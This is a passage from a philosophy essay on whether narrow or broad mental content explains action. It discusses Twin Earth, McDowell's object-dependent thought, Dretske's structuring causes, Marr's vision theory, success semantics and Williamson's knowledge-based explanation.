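Some philosophers have answered Block's doubt by giving narrow content truth conditions of its own. One method adapts an idea of Stalnaker's. Suppose that Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water". His thought's broad content depends on where he learned "water", and its truth depends on what the beaker holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through three possibilities, which give this table:

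| Oscar's situation | Is the thought true if the beaker holds XYZ? | If it holds H2O? | If it holds sulphuric acid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned "water" from XYZ; beaker holds XYZ | True | False | False |
| Learned "water" from H2O; beaker holds H2O | False | True | False |
| Learned "water" from H2O; beaker holds sulphuric acid | False | True | False |

Each row gives a broad content, and Oscar can't tell from his inner state which row he is in. But he can know the *diagonal proposition*, which is given by the diagonal from top left to bottom right. His thought is true in the first two situations, where the beaker holds the same stuff he learned the word from, and false in the third. The diagonal proposition is therefore narrow but can still be true or false.

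To construct the diagonal, we have to imagine Oscar having the same thought in different situations, and Block and Stalnaker asked what "the same thought" means. If it means the same inner symbols, those symbols could have meant that dogs have fur, so the thought could be true in a world with no watery liquid. If it means the same broad content, Oscar's duplicate on Twin Earth doesn't have the thought. If it means the same narrow content, we already need to know the narrow content that the diagonal is supposed to give us.

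David Chalmers avoided this problem in *The Components of Content* (1995) by dividing the content of a thought into a *notional* part, which is narrow and has its own truth conditions, and a *relational* part, which is the familiar broad kind. In later work he explained the narrow part by asking what a person should conclude if the world turned out a certain way. If I learned that all the watery stuff around me had always been XYZ, I would conclude that water was XYZ, not that the lakes contained no water. A Twin Earth scenario is therefore one of the ways my thought that the lakes contain water could turn out to be true, and the same holds for my duplicate's thought.

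This is the best answer to Block, because it gives narrow content a recognisable role in representing the world. But the theorist has to describe the scenarios. If they describe one as having lakes filled with a clear liquid, the worry about "liquid" and "lakes" returns, and they again need enough words whose content doesn't depend on the environment.

### Evans, McDowell and object-dependent thought

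Evans and McDowell thought the problem was more basic than finding the right candidate. They were concerned mainly with *singular thoughts*. Someone who looks at a rose and thinks "that rose is lovely" has a singular thought, whereas "the tallest rose in the garden is lovely" is a descriptive thought, which she could have without ever seeing the garden. On their view, singular thoughts are *object-dependent*, which means that nobody can have one unless its object exists.

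Bertrand Russell had already held that some thoughts contain the thing they are about. But his account could not distinguish the two thoughts in the opera-goer example, "Pavarotti is fat" and "that man is fat", because both would contain the same man and the same property. Evans and McDowell therefore kept Gottlob Frege's idea that we always think of an object in some particular way, or under a *mode of presentation*. They added that some modes of presentation exist only if the object does.

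This gives them their own account of Pierre, who has two modes of presentation of London and doesn't know that they present the same city. But the case doesn't show that either mode needs London to exist. In *Austerity and openness*, Sainsbury separates two claims that McDowell made about names in 1977, first that names for the same thing can differ in sense without descriptions, and second that some senses are unavailable unless the thing named exists. Pierre's case supports the first claim, so the second needs a separate argument.

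In *Singular Thought and the Extent of Inner Space* (1986), McDowell argued against a "fully Cartesian" picture of the mind. Macdonald's *Self-Knowledge and Inner Space* (2006) explains that, on this picture, facts about how things seem to a person are complete in themselves, and the outside world is connected to them only from outside. McDowell objected to the idea that the seeming is the same inner fact whether or not anything is there, but not to the idea that people know infallibly how things seem to them.

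He preferred a *disjunctive* account. When it seems to a woman that there is a tap in front of her, either she sees a tap or she has the mere appearance of one. These are different kinds of fact, even if she can't tell which holds.

McDowell thought that the two-part view was the clearest version of the Cartesian picture. Aasen, in *Thought Without Illusion*, a doctoral thesis, examines his argument in detail. It goes roughly like this:

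1. When two beliefs ascribe the same property to the same object, their outer components are the same, so any difference between them must lie in the inner components.
2. What distinguishes such beliefs is how each one presents the object to the thinker.
3. So the two-part view must place modes of presentation in the inner component.
4. The inner component, taken alone, has no relation to any object. McDowell calls such inner states "blind".
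5. But a mode of presentation has to be a way in which *something* appears to a thinker.
6. So the inner component, taken alone, cannot supply modes of presentation, and the two-part view cannot explain how the world appears to anyone.

Evans had criticised the two-part view in his 1982 book, so McDowell was developing a line of thought that they shared.

These steps don't mention action, so they need another premise to become an argument for the strong claim. The premise is that citing a belief explains an action by showing how the world looked to the person, and so why acting seemed sensible to her. Anscombe's tradition would accept this, and so might many people who think beliefs are causes. If the inner component presents no tap and no water, citing it can't show why going to the kitchen seemed a good idea to her. It could still make her legs move, as an electric current could, but it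 wouldn't be her reason for moving them.

Carruthers regards McDowell's worry about losing touch with the world as a muddle. An internalist can agree that every actual thought occurs in some setting and normally has truth conditions there, and that a person thinking about a cat attends to the cat, not to something in her own mind. The internalist denies only that the thought needs the cat to be the type of thought it is. Two people who think "I am cold" have thoughts of the same type, though each thought is about a different person. It would be strange to say that the type has lost touch with the world because it isn't about anybody in particular.

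That is a good reply to the charge that narrow content cuts people off from the world. It also helps the two-part theorist explain reasons, because anyone who thinks "I am cold" has the same sort of reason to fetch a coat. McDowell could answer that we understand the type only as a pattern among thoughts that are each about someone. He may be right, but even if the relation to a person helps us understand what the type is, the type could still be what explains why someone fetches a coat.

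Aasen objects to a different step in the argument. M. G. F. Martin had shown how someone could hold that two perceptual experiences are of the same repeatable kind and still say that one of them, described from the perceiver's point of view, involves a particular object. Aasen suggests that a two-part theorist can say the same about thought. How things appear to a thinker would depend on both components together, so it wouldn't matter that the inner one presents nothing on its own. Aasen admits that this is less plausible for thought than for perception. When we see a cat, we seem to be seeing that particular animal, but it is less obvious that thinking about a particular animal feels any different from thinking about one just like it.

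An internalist might also insist that appearances must be inner, because people can't tell the cases apart. Simon Blackburn imagined one astronomer who sees a new planet through his telescope, another who sees a different heavenly body in the same position, and a third whose faulty telescope makes it look as though a planet is there. Blackburn said that everything is the same from the astronomers' point of view, and that they therefore understand the same thing by their words.

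McDowell accepted that the astronomers can't tell their situations apart but denied that they must therefore be thinking the same thing. Externalists generally have to allow that thoughts can differ without the thinker being able to tell. If Oscar1 were secretly moved to Twin Earth and stayed for many years, his thoughts would probably come to be about XYZ, and he wouldn't notice the change. Blackburn needed a reason to think that appearances contain only what a person can detect in himself, and McDowell was right that looking inward doesn't supply one. But McDowell's own view implies that if the third astronomer takes himself to be thinking "that planet is bright", he has no such thought.

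### Acting on thoughts about nothing

Macbeth seems to see a dagger in front of him and tries to grab it. There is no dagger, so on Evans and McDowell's view "I will take that dagger" is only a mock thought. Yet he reaches out on purpose, and we would naturally explain the movement by saying what he thought.

Carruthers builds a detailed objection from this kind of example. In one case, a man sees a vicious cat, thinks "that cat is dangerous" and kicks out at it. In another, he is hallucinating the cat, but everything seems the same to him and his foot moves in the same way. He is still trying to protect himself, so the second kick isn't a reflex. If he has no thought about a particular cat, an externalist has to find some other thought to explain the kick.

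The usual reply is that the man has many general beliefs, such as "there is a dangerous cat here", that make sense of what he does and don't depend on any particular cat. Carruthers has two objections. First, the man may not have formed any such belief. He would agree with it if someone asked him, but a belief he is merely ready to form can't cause a kick. Second, his only conscious thought was "that cat is dangerous". If an unconscious general belief explains the kick when there is no cat, it probably explains it when there is a cat too. Conscious thoughts about particular things would then never explain what anybody does, which Carruthers considers absurd.

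The first objection isn't very strong. A man who kicks out at what he takes to be a cat has presumably registered that there is a cat nearby, even if he hasn't put it into words. The second objection is harder to answer. Evans and McDowell could say that the two kicks have different explanations, because similar effects can have different causes, as when people apply for the same job for different reasons. But Carruthers points out that if two ropes fray in the same place and snap at the same moment, we expect them to have been alike and under the same strain. The two kicks are more like the ropes than the job applications, because the man does the same thing in both cases until his foot meets a cat or empty air.

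McDowell's disjunctive account suggests a better reply. Whether he saw a cat or hallucinated one, the man kicked because it seemed to him that a dangerous cat was there. On McDowell's account, even a mere appearance is an appearance *of the world being a certain way*. We understand what it is for a cat merely to seem present by starting from cases where a cat is present. This reply makes sense of the kick without attributing an object-dependent thought to the hallucinating man.

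On this reply, the explanation that covers both kicks no longer mentions a thought about a particular cat, so it doesn't show that anything about the movement depends on such thoughts. The reply also makes a person a poor judge of his own mind. As Macdonald observes, a bystander who can see that no animal is there may know better than the thinker that the thinker isn't having the thought he seems to be having. It is also hard to say what a mere appearance of a thought consists in, and Aasen finds the idea so problematic that the thesis proposes dropping it. On Aasen's revised view, the hallucinating man does have an object-dependent thought, about an object that exists partly because he is thinking of it. This removes the mock thoughts but doesn't support the strong claim, because an object that a thinker's own mind helps to create is not the kind his beliefs were supposed to need.

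Evans and McDowell might also ask what the thought in the hallucination case would be, if there were one. We can't report it by saying "he thinks that that cat is dangerous", since there is no cat for us to refer to, and none of the descriptions works either. Carruthers replies that we can describe it indirectly, as the thought the man would have had if a real cat had been causing his experiences. He admits that this can look like a cheat, because it assumes that the two thoughts share a narrow content without saying what that content is. But it shows that being unable to report a thought in the usual form is a poor reason to deny that it exists. Most of us suppose that a cat thinks something about a bird, even though we can't report exactly what.

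Beliefs about phlogiston present a different problem, because there was never any phlogiston for them to be about. Joseph Priestley discovered in the 1770s that a candle burned unusually brightly in the gas now known as oxygen. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he believed that burning releases phlogiston and that this gas had room to absorb a lot of it. His beliefs about phlogiston still help to explain why he chose the name.

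Evans and McDowell have a good reply. Their claim concerns singular thoughts, whereas chemists introduced the word "phlogiston" for a kind of stuff by describing what it was supposed to do. A descriptive thought doesn't need anything to fit the description, so Priestley had a real thought, though a false one.

But this reply strengthens Segal's suspicion about water, because if a description can explain what Priestley did, a description might do the same for people who think about water. Externalists can respond that Priestley's description used concepts such as burning and air, which were connected to the world. Similarly, the man who kicks at nothing can believe that there is a dangerous cat here because he has met cats, or at least people who have. Macdonald describes a world that has never contained tigers, only "pligers", which look and behave like tigers but have a different biology.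 People there couldn't think about tigers, whether or not an animal was in front of them.

So these examples leave only the weaker version of the strong claim, on which a belief about nothing real can still explain an action if the person's other concepts connect her with the world. To test this version, we need a thinker whose concepts have no such connection. Terence Horgan and other defenders of *phenomenal intentionality*, the view that the felt character of experience fixes some content by itself, describe such a thinker. In their example, aliens build an exact copy of your brain and wire it to a computer, which feeds it signals that keep it matching yours. Horgan and his colleagues find it plausible that the copy would have experiences like yours, and that many of its states would therefore represent the same things as yours.

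McDowell would presumably deny this, since the copy has never encountered anything that could give its appearances their content. But Horgan disputes that appearances have to get their content from such encounters. We can't settle the disagreement by watching what the copy does, because it sends out the same signals as your brain on both views.

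## How a relation to things can explain an action

Suppose the woman has filled a glass at the tap and put it on the table. A minute later she stretches out her right arm, and her hand moves forty centimetres forward and a little to the left. We can also describe her action as reaching for that glass of water. Her duplicate on Twin Earth makes exactly the same movement, so the first description fits her too, but she reaches for a different glass, which contains XYZ.

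A *narrow* description of behaviour mentions only a person's body and how it moves, while a *broad* description also mentions things outside her, such as a glass she is reaching for. Externalists think psychology has to explain why people reach for things, not only how their bodies move.

### What psychology has to explain

Jennifer Hornsby and Philip Pettit each defended the externalist position in 1986, in the volume that contained McDowell's attack on the two-part view. Hornsby argued, roughly, that beliefs and desires don't match up with movements narrowly described. The woman wants the glass and thinks it is on the table, but she probably has no opinion about the angle of her elbow. Her attitudes make sense of her bending it only because that was a way of getting the glass. In "Externalist Explanation" (1993), Christopher Peacocke argued that we often want to explain a relation between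 a person and a thing. A state that already relates the person to that thing seems well suited to explaining it.

Under Fodor's methodological solipsism, a psychologist can't say that the woman reaches for that glass, because this implies that there is a glass. Davis (1987), in *Individualism and Theories of Action*, points out that the psychologist can then only describe how her body moves or say that she does something she *intends* to be a reaching for water, which could be true even if there were no water.

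Davis uses Burge's arthritis patient to argue that an internalist who wants beliefs to cause behaviour faces a dilemma, and the same dilemma arises with the glass. If the woman had grown up with XYZ but been internally just as she is now, her arm movement would have been either the same event or a different one. If it would have been the same event, her belief about water can't be what causes it, since the movement would have happened without that belief. If it would have been a different event, her behaviour can differ while nothing inside her does.

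This dilemma relies on the principle that an event could not have had different causes, which Davis admits Davidson would not have accepted in that form. An internalist can also reply that psychology explains *kinds* of movement, and that both events are of the same kind. The internalist has more difficulty if the action is described by its intention, because that description is narrow only if intentions are narrow, and Gaukroger's exchange with Adams did not settle whether they are.

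Even if the duplicates' reaches are different actions, different mental states need not have caused them. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, illustrates this with two physically identical telephone answering machines. One, sold to single people, greets callers with "I love you." The other, at the Isle of View Hotel, announces the hotel's name, which sounds the same. A linguist would count these as different messages because the machines' surroundings differ, but an engineer would have no reason to count the machines themselves as different.

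An externalist therefore has to argue that the two women's acts of reaching differ in a way that matters to psychology, and that a difference in their minds explains this better than a difference in their kitchens does. Most of the disagreement is about the second claim.

Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, tries to meet Fodor's later test by showing that broad content can explain an outcome with which it has no logical connection. The English word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Baker imagines another community where the word covers only jadeite, and two duplicates, one from each community, who don't know that the minerals differ. Each appears on a local quiz show, looks at a piece of nephrite and says, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins and the other contestant loses. Their beliefs have different truth conditions, which have no logical connection with winning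 a prize.

This seems to pass Fodor's test, but the judges only need to know what the contestants' words mean in their community. If a contestant had played a recording of somebody else saying the sentence, the judges could have given the same verdict without attributing any belief to the machine. So the example doesn't establish that the contents of the contestants' beliefs explain the results. It is safer to draw Baker's more modest conclusion that Fodor had no principled way of excluding broad content while allowing other relational properties, such as being a planet, to be explanatory.

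### If the glass had stood elsewhere

If the glass had been thirty centimetres further to the right, the woman's arm would have moved differently, but she would still have reached for the glass. Only the narrow description of her behaviour would have changed, not the broad one. A list of the muscle contractions in this reach explains how her hand got to where it went, but it doesn't show that her hand would have gone somewhere else if the glass had been there.

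Peacocke and other externalists take this as evidence that a relation to the glass helps explain the reach. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychologists explain an outcome by saying how it would have differed if someone had intervened to change certain factors, including mental states. Moving the glass is an intervention anyone can carry out, so the example fits this more general view of explanation.

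The woman's reach doesn't always follow the glass, however. If somebody quietly moves it while her eyes are shut, she will reach for where it used to be. The glass affects her arm only through light, her eyes and her brain, so an internalist can explain the pattern by citing an inner system that turns certain patterns of light into certain arm movements. Her duplicate has the same system, so the duplicate's arm would follow the duplicate's own glass in the same way.

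Suppose instead that, before the woman sees the glass, somebody replaces it with one that looks the same but contains XYZ. Her arm will move in the same way. So the movement depends on where the glass is, but not on which liquid is in it or which liquid her thoughts are about.

Egan discusses an example from Brian Loar that supports the internalist on this last point. We find a diary by someone who lived on either Earth or Twin Earth, and we don't know which. In one entry, the diarist writes that there will be no swimming today because the water is too rough. We understand why she stayed on the beach, and learning which planet she was on wouldn't improve the explanation. If we gave separate explanations for Earth and Twin Earth, we would miss what the two cases have in common.

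The diary shows that an explanation can leave out the chemistry, but we still assume that the diarist was dealing with some liquid around her in which people swim. Similarly, the internalist's account of the reach explains why the woman's hand arrived *at the glass* only if we add where the glass was. A full explanation therefore includes a relation to the world, though it may be a relation between her body and the glass rather than the content of a mental state.

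### Program explanation

In papers from the late 1980s onwards, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a way for content itself to be relevant. Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules crack the glass by hitting a weak spot. The water's temperature makes it practically certain that *some* molecules will hit hard enough, though it doesn't itself strike the glass. If the molecules that cracked the glass had missed, others would have cracked it instead.

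Jackson and Pettit call this a *program explanation*. It cites a property whose presence ensures that some suitable cause will produce the effect, although the property does not produce it itself. Their analogy is with a computer program, which ensures that a machine will carry out certain steps, although electrical events inside the machine produce them.

If the woman wants the glass of water and sees where it is, some state of her brain will normally send her hand towards it. The particular state depends on where the glass is and on details of her nervous system. Her friend can predict that she will reach for the glass without knowing which neurons will be involved. A neuroscientist who knew only the events behind this one reach would miss the general connection between what she wants, what she sees and where her hand goes.

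The proposal makes it easy for a property to count as explanatory. Being a mosquito bite would explain the swelling, because it more or less ensures that the irritating chemicals are there. Jackson and Pettit could accept this, but then program explanation supports only the weak claim. To support the moderate claim, broad content would have to ensure something that no narrow property ensures. But the two women at their tables both want something that looks and tastes like water and both see where it is, which seems to be enough to guarantee that each will reach for it.

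A critic might also object that ensuring there is a cause is not the same as being one. On its own, this objection is too strong, because it would also mean that the water's temperature doesn't explain why the flask cracked. But the woman's case does differ from the flask's. The water's temperature consists in how its molecules are moving, including the molecules that broke the glass, whereas the woman's past dealings with water aren't made up of anything now happening in her brain.

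Jackson and Pettit themselves thought that some content was narrow. Their *Some Content is Narrow*, first published in 1993, begins by criticising two common defences of narrow content. One is to find a sentence of the form "she believes that P" that is true of a person only if it is true of all her duplicates, but Twin Earth examples make this very hard. The other is to argue that a scientific psychology needs narrow content, usually by appealing to something like methodological solipsism or Stich's autonomy principle. Jackson and Pettit thought these considerations were open to serious objections. They also pointed out that such an argument would show only that content "had better be narrow," not that any content is narrow.

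Their own argument, roughly, starts from how people already use beliefs and desires to predict behaviour. If we know that the woman wants a drink and what she believes about the things in front of her, we can say what she would do if the glass were nearer, or behind a jug, or empty. Her duplicate would do the same in each case. So if part of what we attribute to the woman depends only on what she is disposed to do in various settings, we must also attribute it to her duplicate, which makes that part narrow.

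This argument is more convincing than one about what science requires, because it starts from something people can do. It doesn't settle how to put the shared content into words, and "a glass of clear liquid in front of me" raises the earlier worries about the word "liquid". But if the argument is sound, Jackson and Pettit can hold that the woman's belief about water explains her reach, and that she and her duplicate also share a belief that explains it.

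### How the state came to move the arm

Dretske looked for something that present dispositions could not explain. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets off an effect at a particular moment, as the sight of the glass sets off the woman's reach. A *structuring cause* is whatever set things up so that this trigger has this effect. For example, the structuring cause that explains why pressing a doorbell button makes a bell ring, rather than a light come on, is probably an electrician's wiring of the button to the bell.

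For a reach that the woman learned to make as a child, Dretske's account goes like this:

1. She had an inner state, S, that tended to occur when there was a drink within reach. In Dretske's terms, S *indicated* a drink.
2. When she reached out while in state S, she usually got a drink, and this reward strengthened the connection between S and the movement.
3. She got the reward because S indicated a drink. If S had occurred at random, reaching would usually have got her nothing.
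4. So the fact that S indicated a drink helps to explain why S moves her arm today.

Dretske added that this process gives S the function of indicating a drink, and so gives it a content as well as a cause. S can then misrepresent her surroundings by occurring when there is no drink.

On Dretske's account, the chemistry of S explains why the woman's arm moves now, and what S indicated explains why S has that effect on her arm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists a "dual explanandum strategy" among the responses to the worry that brain states leave mental states with no causal role. The name fits Dretske's account, since his two explanations explain different things and don't compete. If he is right, the moderate claim is true, because a complete description of the woman's present brain wouldn't include how S came to be connected with her arm.

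Swampman is an obvious difficulty for Dretske's account. Suppose that lightning produces a replica of the woman, who sits down at the table and reaches for the glass. The replica has S, connected to her arm in the same way, but she has never learned anything. On Dretske's account, S therefore has no function in her and represents nothing, so she doesn't reach because she believes there is a drink there. Dretske accepted this, but it is hard to believe, since she would tell us that she is thirsty.

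Still, S came to be connected with the replica's arm through lightning and an enormous coincidence, not through years of being thirsty and getting drinks. The replica therefore doesn't refute Dretske's explanation of the ordinary woman's wiring, but she does cast doubt on his further claim that a belief explains an action by explaining such wiring. The replica's reach seems to have the same kind of explanation as the woman's, even though the history is missing. *Psychological Explanation and Behavior Broadly Conceived* (1997) would let an externalist deny this, since it treats the basic units of behaviour as directed at goals that depend partly on history. But someone who thinks the replica is obviously trying to get a drink will find this hard to accept too.

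Dretske's account also gives no direct reason to distinguish water from XYZ. If the glasses in the woman's childhood had contained XYZ, reaching for them would have been just as rewarding, and she would have ended up with the same wiring. But if they had contained seawater, she would have learned to leave them alone. So her relation to something drinkable affected what she learned, though its chemical formula did not. A Twin Earth story can't show this, because it compares only histories that leave the brain the same.

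A more serious limitation is that people act on beliefs they have only just acquired. If the woman reads a note saying there is lemonade behind the cereal, she may reach there at once, although no past reward has connected that belief with that movement. Dretske can say that she learned to use the simpler concepts that make up the belief. That seems plausible, but it makes the link between the history of the belief's content and the movement much less direct.

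### A test case in the science of vision

Philosophers have also looked for evidence in how psychologists classify mental states. Burge thought that David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision was a clear example of a successful theory that used broad content. The theory is about how the visual system works out three-dimensional shapes from two-dimensional images on the retinas.

Marr described the process in stages. An early representation, the *primal sketch*, records how brightness changes across the image. A later one, the *2.5-D sketch*, records how far the visible surfaces are from the viewer and which way they face. Many different scenes could produce the same image, so the system must also rely on assumptions about the world, such as that a moving pattern usually comes from a rigid object. Shimon Ullman proved that three different views of four points not all in one plane are enough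 to fix the points' three-dimensional arrangement, if the object is rigid and we ignore perspective. If the woman turns her glass on the table, her visual system can use this assumption to recover its shape, because glasses don't change shape as they turn.

Burge's argument, slightly shortened from Egan's presentation, is this:

1. Marr's theory explains vision partly by what visual states represent.
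2. It identifies what these states represent by the things that normally cause them.
3. So if the normal causes had been different, the states would have represented different things.
4. Different normal causes could have produced the same physical events in a person's eyes and brain.
5. So duplicates could have visual states with different contents, and Marr's theory would classify those states differently.

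Gabriel Segal rejected the second step. Suppose a visual state normally results from the edge of an object on Earth, but from a thin shadow on another planet. Burge would say the state represents an edge on Earth and a shadow on the other planet. Segal would give it a single, more general content that covers both, so that duplicates share it. His reason was that what a state represents at one stage of processing depends heavily on what the next stage uses, and the next stage uses the same thing in both places.

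Egan objects that Segal's contents would have to include every possible normal cause of a state, so they would become wildly complicated lists of alternatives. Such a list seems unlikely to help explain the next stage of processing any better than a simple fact about the image could.

Egan herself objects to the first step. Marr wrote about edges and surfaces, but not everything a scientist writes in presenting a theory is part of it. Niels Bohr used familiar pictures to help people understand his account of the atom, and Marr may likewise have mentioned surfaces to make his calculations easier to follow. Egan's main evidence is that Marr's theory would still be true of a person whose surroundings changed so much that, by Burge's standard, her visual states had new contents. Her visual system would perform the same calculations by the same method, and only the description of what the calculations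 were about would change.

This is a good argument if the purpose of Marr's theory is to describe a mechanism. Burge could reply that its purpose is to explain how people see what is around them, and that describing the calculations alone doesn't do this. Marr's text supports both views to some extent. Egan doubts that philosophers will settle the matter by examining scientific practice unless they first find a better way to tell a psychological theory apart from the explanations that accompany it.

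### Narrow states and broad facts

In later work Egan accepted much of what externalists say about content but still denied that this makes psychological states broad. Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) responds to an objection from Peacocke, who thought that if computations involve only the non-semantic properties of inner states, computational psychology can explain only non-semantic facts. But psychologists also want to explain facts such as the woman's seeing how far away the glass is, so there would be a "massive mismatch" between what they want to explain and the means they use.

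Egan replies that a theory can describe a mechanism in purely mathematical terms, and psychologists can then add an *interpretation* that matches its states to things in the world. For example, one part of the visual system computes a number from the small difference between the images in the woman's two eyes. In her normal surroundings this number varies with the distance of the glass, so psychologists can reasonably interpret it as representing distance. If she lived where light travelled along curved paths, the mechanism would produce the same number from the same images, but the number would no longer match the distance, and her hand would probably miss the glass.

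We therefore need the mathematical description to explain how the mechanism works, and the interpretation to explain how its working amounts to *seeing* how far away the glass is. Egan thinks the interpretation should usually assign broad content, because the question was about the woman's surroundings. Marr himself interpreted states in terms of the outside world, and used features of the image only when nothing suitable outside corresponded to a state. But the mechanism would be the same mechanism without this content. On this view, narrowly described states can explain broadly described facts, as long as we also say how the states are related to their surroundings.

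Egan supports this with an example that Martin Davies had used for the opposite purpose. Suppose that part of one creature's visual system, the "visex", is physically identical to part of another creature's auditory system, the "audex". If a surgeon swapped them, neither creature's behaviour would change. Egan concludes that they are the same computational mechanism, although one represents depth and the other some property of sounds. The computational description is therefore narrower than internalism requires, since it leaves out the rest of the creature's body as well as the outside world.

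There may be real cases of this kind. In Marr's theory, the first stage of vision is a filter that blurs the image slightly and picks out sharp changes in brightness. Its output is ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image, G is the blurring function (a bell-shaped curve), ∗ applies what precedes it across the whole image, and ∇² measures how abruptly brightness changes from point to point. The formula doesn't refer to light or objects. Egan thinks each of our senses probably contains a device that performs the same calculation.

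Classifying mechanisms this way makes explanations more general. If we describe the woman's visual system separately from her kitchen, we can work out what it would do in other kitchens, in bent light or on Twin Earth. Physicists explain the fall of a leaf in a similar way, by describing the leaf and the wind separately and then combining the two descriptions. Building the surroundings into the description of the mechanism would make it harder to see what each contributes. Egan doesn't conclude that all psychology must work this way. Social psychologists often take people's abilities for granted and ask how they behave in a particular society, so they have less reason to classify mental states narrowly.

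Peacocke wanted an explanation of why the woman is in a state that is *by its nature* about the glass, and he thought that a narrow state plus some facts about her kitchen explained something else. Egan answers that this demand comes from everyday ways of classifying mental states, which a science may abandon, just as chemists abandoned everyday ways of classifying substances. That is a fair answer for a science of vision, but it helps less in understanding how everyday explanations work, since those are the ones that mention the glass.

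Egan's approach also requires a narrow description of the mechanism. Marr gave formulas for some early stages of vision. Nobody has anything comparable for wanting a drink of water or believing that there is one on the table, so for now we can identify the states that send the woman to the table only by what they are about.

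## Whether truth and knowledge explain what belief alone does not

A thirsty woman believes that the glass on the table holds water, so she reaches for it. If it does hold water, she gets her drink. If it holds white vinegar, she makes the same movement, takes a mouthful and spits it out. Her thirst and her belief explain why she tried to get a drink in both cases, but not why she succeeded in only one. The obvious difference is that her belief was true only in that case.

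To see what truth explains, we need to compare a thinker with a duplicate who is wrong. The two Oscars don't provide that comparison, because each has true beliefs about his own liquid. Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, observes that philosophers who explain behaviour by beliefs have mostly explained only attempts. On their view, beliefs and desires explain the attempt, and whether it succeeds depends on the world.

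### Success semantics

Some philosophers think the link between truth and success determines what a belief is about. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that a chicken might count as believing that a certain sort of caterpillar is poisonous if it avoids such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences. Avoiding them is useful to the chicken only if they are poisonous, so their being poisonous is what would make its belief true. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990 into a theory called *success semantics*. Its main principle is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that an action caused jointly by the belief and a desire will satisfy that desire.

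The woman's belief about the glass could combine with many desires. If she is thirsty, she will drink from the glass. If she wants to help a wilting plant, she will pour the contents on the soil, and if she wants to put out a burning napkin, she will pour them on the flames. All these actions will work if the glass holds water. According to success semantics, that is why her belief is about water in the glass.

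The guarantee is hard to state exactly. She may pour real water on a plant that is plastic, so the principle has to require that her other relevant beliefs are true too. The glass may also slip from her hand. A defender could say that she tacitly believed it wouldn't slip, but it is less plausible that she has a tacit belief about every mishap that could stop her from drinking. The principle also takes for granted what would satisfy her desire, so desires need a separate account.

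We can explain this one drink without mentioning truth, by saying that she believed the glass held water and that it did. Paul Horwich and other *deflationists*, who think that "true" is mainly a convenient device for making general statements, would say the same about each of her successes. That seems right, but the explanation still includes a fact about the world outside her, what was in the glass. An internalist can accept this, as long as that fact is treated as part of what happened to her and not part of her psychology.

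### Shea on success and failure

Nicholas Shea gave representation a larger role in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He wrote about the inner states that scientists cite to explain how animals and machines do things, not the beliefs of whole persons. His account begins with a *task function*, an outcome that a system produces reliably in varied conditions. The system must produce this outcome because natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has favoured it, or because somebody designed the system to produce it.

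The system's inner states must also have some relation to the world that helps the system achieve the outcome. Some states correlate with outside conditions, as a thermometer's reading does with temperature. Others are related to one another in ways that match relations among things in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Shea holds, roughly, that a state represents the condition whose relation to it explains how the system performs its task.

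Suppose a rat has learned to find water in a maze, and one of its inner states tracks its location. When the state is correct, the rat turns left and drinks. An experimenter then moves the rat to another arm of the maze without changing the state, and the rat turns left into a wall. A description of the rat's brain explains the left turn both times. To explain why only one turn led to water, we have to compare the state with the rat's actual location. On Shea's account, this is how correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure.

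Dretske used an inner state's relation to the world to explain how the state came to control a movement. Shea uses that relation to explain what the movement achieves, so his account applies even when the rat takes a new route. But his account also depends on history, which gives the rat its task. He therefore accepts that a replica like Swampman would represent nothing when it first formed, though it could soon start to acquire representations as its behaviour helped it to learn and survive.

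The rat's narrow properties don't determine whether it finds the water, so Shea's explanation covers something that narrow content alone does not. An internalist could reply, much as Egan does about vision, that a narrow mechanism and a map of the maze together explain each success. Shea can point out that this would give a separate explanation for each route and miss what the successes have in common, which is that the rat finds water because its inner state matches where it is.

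### Succeeding by luck

Pavese argues that someone can try to do something and succeed without doing it intentionally. If so, an attempt does not contain everything mental about an action. In an example from the philosophical literature, Mary plants a bomb in her uncle's house and presses the button on a remote control. A satellite intercepts the signal and sends her uncle a warning, but the frequency of the warning happens to set off the bomb, which kills him. Mary means to kill him and has good reason to believe that pressing the button will do it. Yet it seems wrong to say that she kills him intentionally, because she succeeds by a fluke.

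Mary's plan went wrong before it produced its result, and that alone might explain the verdict. A second example avoids this complication. Cindy wrongly believes that someone has rigged a lottery for her, so she expects the shop to hand her the winning ticket. She buys the ticket and wins. Buying the ticket worked exactly as she expected, but she didn't win the lottery intentionally. Pavese explains both cases by arguing that neither woman *knew* her plan would work, although each believed it would and was right.

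In an apparent counterexample from Davidson, a man presses hard on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to sign every copy at once, but doesn't believe he will manage it. If he succeeds, he seems to have signed them all intentionally. Pavese replies that the man still knows he is sufficiently likely to succeed.

Pavese also argues that a success requires the world to be a certain way, so only a state that also requires this can explain it. That principle seems too strong. We can explain why the woman got her drink by citing her belief and adding, as a separate fact, that there was water in the glass. The examples do show that a true belief isn't always enough for doing something intentionally, but they don't yet show that knowledge makes a difference to what happens, because the bomb goes off with or without knowledge.

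### The burglar

Timothy Williamson argued that knowledge makes a difference to what happens. Knowledge is *factive*, meaning that nobody can know something that isn't so. Most philosophers have therefore treated it as a belief plus some facts outside the mind. In *A State of Mind*, Williamson (2000) holds instead that knowing is itself a mental state, as believing is. Believing *truly*, in his view, is a mental state combined with a fact about the world.

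Williamson's best-known example is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, at the risk of being caught. We might explain this by saying that the burglar knew when he entered that there was a diamond in the house. Williamson thinks it would be a worse explanation to say only that the burglar had a true belief that there was one. He might have believed it only because someone told him there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. His belief that the house contained a diamond would then be true, but he would probably give it up and leave after looking under the bed.

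For example, suppose that of 100 burglars with a true belief that there is a diamond in the house, 80 know it and 20 rely on the false tip about the bed. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second keep searching all night, 76 burglars persist, 72 from the first group and 4 from the second. The probability that a burglar persists is then 0.90 given that he knows about the diamond, but 0.76 given only that his belief is true.

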